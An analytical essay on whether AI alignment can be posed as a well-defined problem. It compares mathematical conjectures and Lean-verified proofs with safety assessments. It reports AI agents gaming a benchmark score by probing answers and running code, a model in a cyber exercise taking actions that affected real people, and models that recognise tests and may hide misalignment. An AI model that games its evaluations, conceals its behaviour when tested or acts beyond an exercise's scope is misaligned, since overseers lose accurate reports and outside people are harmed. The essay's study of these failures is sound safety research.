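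Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn more from reading its code than from running it. If the same can happen to a real network's weights, studying the finished network may be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC's researchers plan to watch the training process as well.

A disproof might change more. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center could lose confidence in their assumption and work on something else, and Dunbar and Aaronson would take the disproof as evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and that AI models may contain them.

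Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since put most of their effort into a related idea, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it says that for any type of network, there should be a way to use the weights to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as by running it on random inputs. They have a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, and the center has opened a public contest to improve on it. But they acknowledge in the overview that they have no clear definition of "mechanistic", their word for the kind of method that would count.

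Researchers at the Alignment Research Center also hope to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, which would deal with both deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose). According to the center's overview, nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture.

### "This AI will be nice"

Recognising a disastrous output is harder than recognising one that ends in n zeros, and one reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected that this is the hard part of alignment. The reader gave the example of young people who treat an AI system as a mentor and repeatedly have their questionable ideas validated. This might harm them even though no single answer is a catastrophe. ARC's plan does need a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, as better or worse. The overview's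 author thinks this is the most neglected part of the agenda.

Aaronson encountered the same gap through a different approach. When OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team hoped that theorems from complexity theory could show how a weak but trustworthy checker might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth. One candidate was the theorem IP = PSPACE, which concerns a checker with limited computing power and a prover with unlimited power who may lie. By asking random questions, the checker can become convinced of any true statement from a very large class, and the prover has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one.

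But someone first has to write the statement in mathematical form. Aaronson doesn't know how to do that for a claim such as "this AI will be nice", and suggests this step may be about 90% of the problem. He still hopes something will come of the approach, though he had remarked earlier that AI safety experts were keener on these theorems than he was.

His objection doesn't apply to everything people might want an AI system to prove. "This program meets this specification" is already a mathematical statement, and a reliable answer could help a developer. But such theorems only help once someone has chosen the specification.

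Perhaps defining the problem should come first. In an online discussion of million-dollar prizes for alignment, one participant seriously suggested that the first one should go to whoever clearly defines the problem. Another agreed that this would be most of the work, but worried that such a prize could be too vague compared with the Clay prizes.

I think that worry is justified, because no proof can show that a definition captures what people meant. Hilbert's 6th problem was partly a request for definitions, and Kolmogorov's axioms for probability are a good answer largely because so much later mathematics uses them. A prize committee would have to judge a definition before it had that kind of evidence.

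### Whether there is a stable target

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that anyone could write such a definition. He first claims that alignment is not well defined, and he argues separately that nobody could guarantee it in general even if the target were fixed.

Großmann thinks people have to set the target for an AI system beforehand, because if they judged it by its results, almost any failure could become "misalignment". He imagines a system that in 2000 invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have been aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone judging by results would have to relabel the system as misaligned.

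Researchers have to choose what an AI system should be aligned with. It could be what people instruct, intend, prefer or value, or what is in their interest, and these can conflict. People also disagree with each other, and their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. Even narrow cases require a choice. Researchers who set out to remove bias from a language system's word associations deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide that the first link was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the meaning of "queen".

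The values that AI systems are meant to align with also change. Views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within decades, and AI systems may cause some of the next changes. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where a system's actions alter the values by which people will later judge it. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. An unchanged system could then look better aligned than it did before.

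Disagreement and change don't by themselves rule out an exact statement, because a list can name whose instructions count and on what date. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The system's influence on people is harder to deal with, because fixing a date helps little if we care whether people will still approve later and the system can affect that approval. ARC's overview treats a closely related question as a technical problem: how to train an AI system to improve the world in the user's eventual judgement, rather than to influence that judgement.

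Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) instead accept that people hold different values and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but replies that the problem then becomes how to define a fair process.

He is right that it moves the problem, but I think the move is worth making. People with different values can sometimes agree on a procedure and repeat it when their values change, and an outsider can check whether they followed it. But the procedure can't protect them from an AI system that has already influenced the people taking part.

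### Wicked problems

Planners have had a similar argument. In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called social policy problems "wicked problems" because, in their view, they cannot be solved the way scientific problems can. Two of the properties they listed matter most for a problem list. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on the kind of solution they have in mind. It also has no stopping rule. People can't tell when they have finished, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

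*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts sewers with public transport. Engineers understand how to bring water into a city and take waste out, and can find a near-optimal design. Designing a transport system involves many more choices, each with good and bad consequences to weigh.

Their ten problems are those of AI2050, a $125 million programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and come from the list that Manyika maintains. The programme starts from an imagined 2050 in which AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and its list covers the problems people would have had to solve to get there. Leech and colleagues consider whether these are wicked:

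| Their view | Problems on the AI2050 list |
|---|---|
| There are accepted criteria for success | 1. Overcoming the limits of current AI; 4. Achieving great applications |
| Better candidates for wickedness, because they directly involve human values | 3. Aligning AI with human goals; 6. Letting everyone take part; 7. Deploying AI responsibly; 8. Handling geopolitical disruption; 9. Governing AI well |
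| There is no stopping rule | 10. Working out what it means to be human in the age of AI |
| Not classified individually | 2. Assuring that systems perform as they should; 5. Handling economic disruption |

Alignment fits both of Rittel and Webber's properties fairly well. The first two entries in the Shallow Review's list show how the formulation of the problem depends on the solution a researcher has in mind. "Value is fragile and hard to specify" is most pressing for someone who plans to give a machine the right values, and "Corrigibility is anti-natural" for someone who plans to keep the power to correct it. Neither entry includes a criterion for when to stop working on it.

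Leech and colleagues reply that suitably precise and realistic versions of the ten problems are not wicked, and that there is hope of solving them at least in part. They separate questions of fact from questions of value. Once people agree on how to weigh the outcomes, the factual questions should have near-optimal answers.

ARC's conjecture supports this reply, since it has a definitive formulation and a clear stopping point, but getting them meant leaving out the question of what counts as disastrous. Leech and colleagues assume an agreement that is a large part of what Großmann thinks people cannot reach.

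Favouring precise problems also carries a risk, because a list that admitted only entries with clear criteria could neglect the problems that involve values. Leech and colleagues call the first and fourth problems, the two with accepted criteria, "the accelerator pedal", and note that they are the most intensely researched and best funded.

### The neutral third party

To test whether an entry is precise enough, a list's author can imagine giving the statement and a proposed solution to a competent person who has no stake in the result and can't ask them what the words mean. The entry passes if that person could say whether the problem is solved.

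ARC's conjecture passes the test, but "Value is fragile and hard to specify" fails because it isn't clear what a solution would look like. Detecting outputs that look good but were produced for the wrong reasons also fails for now. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal partly passes, because the third party could check whether people followed an agreed process but might not be able to tell whether the process was fair.

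An author can try this before anyone has a real solution, by inventing a few and showing them to several outsiders. These should include the easiest solution that fits the wording. If the outsiders disagree about whether that one counts, the statement is still too vague. If they all accept it and the author is disappointed, the statement is exact but describes the wrong problem. Many specialists felt roughly this way about Fefferman's statement C.

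## Deciding what counts as a solution

A neutral third party can sometimes check a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem by hand in a few minutes. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable 5, in a single social media post. Ott-Heinrich Keller had stated the general conjecture in 1939, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

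### A counterexample to check by hand

The conjecture is about maps that move the points of a space using polynomials, which are formulas made by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches or squeezes the space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map sends every point back to where it started.

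A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needs to be a polynomial map that has a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and sends two different points to the same point, so that it has no inverse. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* explains that maps with either property are easy to find, and that finding one with both was difficult.

Alpöge's map takes a point (x, y, z) to a point (X, Y, Z). It is shorter to write with u = 1 + xy and v = 4 + 3xy:

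X = u³z + y²uv

Y = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v

Z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Start with the point (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so u and v are both −1/2, and y² = 9/4. Then:

X = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Y = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

Z = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) has the same xy, u, v and y², so X is again −1/4. Every term of Y and Z changes sign, so both are still 0. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), u = 1, X equals z, and Y and Z are 0. The map therefore sends all three points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

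The determinant takes longer to compute by hand. It combines nine derivatives, and after much cancellation only −2 is left. Computer algebra software can compute it in moments. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the older, two-dimensional conjecture stayed open.

Checkers can make mistakes even when a solution is easy to check. The blogger minimaxir gave the formula to 14 AI models without web access. Seven confirmed it, and five wrongly rejected it on the grounds that the determinant was not constant. But readers can do the calculation themselves instead of weighing the models' answers.

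### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Nobody could check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by hand. The version Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 had about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps and a few axioms. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. This is true whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and even if no one understands it.

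Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as meaningful, but it is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

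A Lean expert would spot that error at once. Other statements are harder to read. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay problems, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

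The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Excluding 1 keeps that arbitrary choice out of the hypothesis.

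The certification covered four things that could have gone wrong:

| Possible fault | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not really the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched |
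| The proof relies on a bug or an extra assumption | Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

The last fault was a real possibility, because Lean's developers had dealt with a bug in the kernel that summer. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported most of the checks on the day of the announcement. One independent checker, nanoda, went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

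Only checking the statement required an understanding of the mathematics, and experts had done that before Alpöge's proof existed. Anyone writing a problem list can do the same where possible by publishing a formal statement and having people with no stake in the answer examine it before a solution exists.

Understanding the proof takes longer than certifying it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) offered a 265-page working guide, written with the help of AI models. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 numbered hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed Alpöge's shortened version of the proof, dated 25 November, which has 76,000 lines.

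### Proofs that mathematicians could not settle, or settled wrongly

Most published mathematics has no formal version, so other mathematicians judge it by reading it. This usually works, but the dispute over the abc conjecture shows how it can fail.

The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, if the product is raised to any fixed power above 1, c exceeds the result only finitely many times.

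In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, using a theory Mochizuki had developed that few other people could follow. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with Mochizuki in 2018 and concluded that the argument for Corollary 3.12 of the third paper had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified and misunderstood the theory. A journal based at Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021, but this did not persuade most of the sceptics. Both sides agreed on what the conjecture was but disagreed about whether one step of the proof followed from the steps before it.

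Mathematicians have also accepted proofs that were wrong. The second half of Hilbert's 16th problem is about limit cycles, which are closed loops that the solutions of certain differential equations spiral towards or away from. Hilbert asked how many loops there can be when the equations use polynomials of a given degree. A natural first step is to show that any single system has finitely many. Henri Dulac published a proof of this in 1923, and mathematicians relied on it until Yulij Ilyashenko found a gap in it in 1981.

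In the 1950s Ivan Petrovsky and Evgenii Landis announced that systems of degree two have at most three limit cycles. They withdrew the proof in the 1960s, and by 1980 mathematicians in China had found examples with four. Plemelj's answer to the 21st problem lasted even longer, though part of the trouble was that people read the question differently.

Mathematicians have therefore not always been reliable at checking proposed solutions, and they can miss an error for decades. Still, each of these errors was in a particular place, and a formal check would have stopped there. A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would also end the argument about whether the conjecture is true, but no comparable check exists for the most important question in alignment.

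### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, treat crisp and fuzzy tasks as two ends of a spectrum, and they don't consider all fuzzy tasks difficult to judge. People can tell whether a picture has a bus in it, even though they find it hard to define exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. The researchers worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, so that asking more people doesn't remove the error. Deciding what an experiment implies about an AI system that doesn't exist yet may be such a task.

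Alignment research has to end in a judgement of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues call it an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence of how likely the next AI system is to be safe. They count a system as safe if it is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should also be calibrated, so that if a forecaster gives a 1% chance of danger in many cases, about 1% of them turn out to be dangerous.

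Weather forecasters can test their calibration against thousands of days of weather, but AI developers have only a few generations of systems. They also can't safely test a very capable system by giving it a real chance to cause serious harm.

Researchers therefore use proxies. They put the model in a simulated dangerous situation, look inside the model for signs of deception, or try a technique on a weaker model that couldn't do much damage. They then have to judge whether the simulation was convincing, whether the internal signal indicates deception, or whether the technique still works on a stronger model.

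Scientists in other fields also depend on indirect measurements and flawed judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the ether, a substance supposed to carry light. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but think it works less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, the correction may come only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

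They also expect the problem to get worse as AI agents do more of the research. Developers train these agents partly on human approval, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. The paper gives the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Careful reviewers could learn to catch this mistake, but a model might also recognise an AI-written test from subtler features of its style.

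### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model might notice that a scenario is unusually neat, that its supposed colleagues never behave like real people, or that the situation resembles published tests from its training data. Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but the model may then behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the consequences are real.

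A model can behave differently in tests than elsewhere without secretly planning to. Training can reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests and teach the model little about other situations. Researchers also can't rely on asking the model whether it recognised a test, because its answer may leave this out.

An incident at the AI Security Institute shows how this makes a test harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. When researchers later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models behaved better, but they also said more often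 that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

The original runs were unusually informative because the actions had real effects, but those effects are also why nobody should repeat the runs. The replays were safer but did not establish what caused the improvement.

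### Ten tests and one shared flaw

A developer might use many tests to make up for the flaws in each one. How much this helps depends on whether the tests fail independently.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer has ten tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. Safe models always pass. The new model passes all ten.

Let m be the chance that a dangerous model would pass every test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is dangerous after all is

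0.1 × m / (0.1 × m + 0.9)

If the tests are independent, m is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million, and the remaining risk is about 1 in 90 million.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any dangerous model through, perhaps because dangerous models can recognise them all as tests. Then m is slightly more than 0.05, and the remaining risk is about 0.55%, or 1 in 180, which is almost half a million times higher than it was without the possibility of a shared flaw.

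| Tests passed | Risk left if the tests are independent | Risk left with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.64% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.56% |
| 10 | About 1 in 90 million | 0.55% |

Because the tests may share a flaw, the last five barely lower the risk, and a thousand more of the same kind would not bring it below 0.55%. The developer would do better to look for the flaw, or to find a test that doesn't depend on the same assumption.

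The remaining risk also depends far more on the 5% than on anything the tests measured. It would be 0.11% if the 5% were 1%, and 2.2% if it were 20%. At 20%, passing ten tests would be no stronger evidence than passing a single independent one. The developer can't learn which figure is right from ten passes, because a safe model would pass whether or not the tests were flawed, so someone has to estimate it by other means.

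Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example with ten research papers that each offer evidence that a model isn't scheming. If all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if no paper contains a mistake. AI agents with the same training may also have written the papers, and reviewers with the same blind spots may have approved them. Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique. Others may be unknown, or may appear only when a more capable model learns to do something all the papers assumed it couldn't.

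Dividing the work into smaller questions doesn't remove the difficulty. In many proposals for scalable oversight (ways for people or weaker AI systems to judge the work of stronger ones), people judge the parts and then combine the answers. This works for a deductive argument, where the conclusion is true if every step is sound. But the answers in a safety assessment are probabilities, so to combine them, people also need to know how the answers depend on each other. Engineers in other safety-critical fields have methods for mapping such dependencies, which may help with the known ones.

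### Experts grading a safety assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a real assessment of this kind. Its section on misalignment is built from eight claims, most of them expressed in words such as "unlikely" and "low". The third is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Four arguments support this claim:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
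- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong makes it somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the actual training produced it.
- Anthropic's alignment tests make it unlikely.

Four moderately strong arguments can justify a strong conclusion if they are unlikely to all be wrong together. Here, a single problem could weaken at least two of them. If models can recognise tests and hide their misalignment, both the new models' test results and the good record of earlier models that passed similar tests are less reassuring. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but readers still have to decide how much this should lower their confidence in the conclusion.

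METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

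In effect, they accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. A referee who rejected much of a mathematical proof would send the paper back, and the theorem would remain unproved. In a safety assessment, the reasons also affect how long the conclusion holds. If a model is safe because its training worked, there may be some hope that the next model trained the same way will be safe too. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

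METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts in reviews before and since. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

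The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report could reasonably have reached a different judgement. By contrast, anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks of the Riemann proof.

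In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that verification is the wrong thing to ask for at present, because AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could draw their own conclusions and judge how well the investigators had done their work.

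Publishing the evidence would let more people look for a shared flaw, which is hard to find for those who share the assumption behind it. The question would still be imprecise, though, and companies will withhold some of the evidence to protect trade secrets.

### What solving alignment would mean

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a definition of solving the alignment problem that is fairly demanding but does not require perfection. By his definition, people have solved the problem if they have avoided a takeover by misaligned AI, have built superintelligent AI agents of the dangerous kind, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can get a significant part of those benefits from these agents.

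Never building such agents would avoid the problem rather than solve it. But the agents don't need to share human values, and it would count as a solution if people could control them and get good work out of them anyway. Carlsmith also rejects the much higher standard of an AI system that people would happily give unlimited power. He doesn't require present methods to keep working on every more capable system anyone might build later.

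A neutral third party could use this definition to judge a history of the period written afterwards, though there would be some argument about what counts as a "main" benefit. It would be less useful on the day before a deployment, when nobody knows whether there will be a takeover. Carlsmith treats verification separately, since people can have a safe system without being able to show that it is safe. A list based on this definition would therefore need separate entries for building a safe system and for knowing that it is safe.

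Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues about judging the research as it proceeds. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argued that people can evaluate empirical alignment work much as they evaluate normal science, by repeating an experiment, varying it, and checking whether its results predict anything new. Carlsmith expected conceptual work to be harder to evaluate, because it depends more on arguments that experts judge differently and that experiments can't easily settle.

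The two positions are mostly compatible. Bowkis and colleagues also put the code for an experiment at the crisp end, and they worry most about combining results and applying them to stronger systems. They differ from Carlsmith on how much judgement an ordinary experiment requires. Someone looking for bad behaviour in a model must decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what the model does. Carlsmith could fairly answer that scientists make such decisions all the time and that their colleagues often catch the bad ones. That is a good reason to trust a single well-replicated result about current models, but a weaker reason to trust a safety assessment that rests on hundreds of results and concerns a model nobody has tested in the situations that matter.

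Researchers can make part of the problem well defined by creating cases where they know the answer. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another team tries to discover it. Everyone can then agree on whether the second team succeeded. It is still a matter of judgement whether the same method would find an objective that arose by accident, so the list's author should state that as a separate question and say who is to answer it.

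## What happens when an alignment problem is given a score

When researchers plant a hidden objective in a model, they know the right answer and can measure results against it. A list's author can apply this idea more widely by giving each entry a score, such as the share of test questions on which a model behaves well. The entry then has some of the clarity of a conjecture, because anyone who runs the test can see whether a new method beats the old one. But unlike a proof, which settles the conjecture itself, the score is only a proxy for the property people care about.

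The two best tests of this approach come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, in April and August 2026. In both, researchers gave AI agents an alignment problem with a score and left them to work on it for days.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become better than people at some kind of work, people will have to train and supervise systems whose output they can't fully judge. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates that situation on a small scale, with a weak AI model in place of the people. The weak model, called the teacher, labels a set of training examples and gets many of them wrong. Researchers then train a stronger model, the student, on those labels. The student's performance can range from no better than the teacher's to as good as if it had learned from correct labels.

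The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

The result is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and the ceiling is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student reaches 64.6%, and 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%. A student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

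Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show how large the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is. If the teacher were right 78% of the time, a PGR of 0.97 would mean a gain of less than two percentage points, so a list entry that uses the score also has to specify the models and data. Researchers also need correct labels to measure the ceiling and grade the test. They wouldn't have those labels for work that nobody can judge, so a high PGR is evidence about the real problem rather than a measurement of it.

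### Nine agents and five days

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated workspace, shared a forum and code store with the others, and had access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, and otherwise left them alone. After five more days, the best PGR was 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost at about $18,000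 for 800 hours of agent time, or $22 an hour.

One of the odd methods, with a PGR of 0.75, scores each training example by how well the teacher's label fits the patterns inside the strong model, for instance whether examples that the strong model represents similarly have the same label. It then trains the student on the half with the higher scores. Without the vague starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

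The figure of 0.97 should be read with caution, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so were partly tuning their methods to the test. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers used two of the agents' methods from the chat task to train models to judge solutions to maths and coding problems. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 in maths but reduced performance in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

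The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents trained the same method with many random starting values and kept the luckiest run.
- Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label.

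The last trick follows from the PGR formula. On a test of 1,000 questions, with the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, one more correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005. An agent that sees the exact score can therefore learn a question's label by flipping its answer and checking whether the score rises or falls. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests resistant to such tricks, but none of them had predicted these. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

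Finally, the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top performers and give it a PGR of 0.78, so the trial apparently did not use the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect that they failed to get a clear enough signal from the production model, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so. A null result with one method doesn't show that the agents' work is useless at scale, but it fits the researchers' observation that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

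### Ten failures with several benchmarks each

The August study was broader and better protected against such tricks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten ways in which models misbehave, with three to five public benchmarks for each. A team of five agents, this time running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model on one chip for about half an hour, and receive a score. It could not train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and an AI monitor read its code before each run.

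The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes. A model that starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.9, out of a possible 1, has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which makes it hard to do well by excelling only at the easy ones. The geometric mean multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. Three benchmarks at 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets a total of zero.

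The best method for each failure closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to the results that Chen and colleagues give:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
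| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
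| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

These improvements carried over to tests that the agents had not worked on. Each failure had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers also used Petri, an audit tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, while an AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only about 14 billion weights.

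But a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods each, ranked from near the bottom of the leaderboard to the top. On deception, the untrained model's audit score was 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. The researchers treat this as an open question because four methods per failure are too few to show where the benefit levels off. If the pattern holds, much of the effort spent on the top half of a leaderboard improves safety very little.

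The check on general ability was also loose. It was supposed to reject any method that damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the test was so small that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later revised the paper in two ways that fit the evidence. They renamed it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to failures that people already know how to describe and test. They also added "largely" to the abstract's claim that the methods preserve capability.

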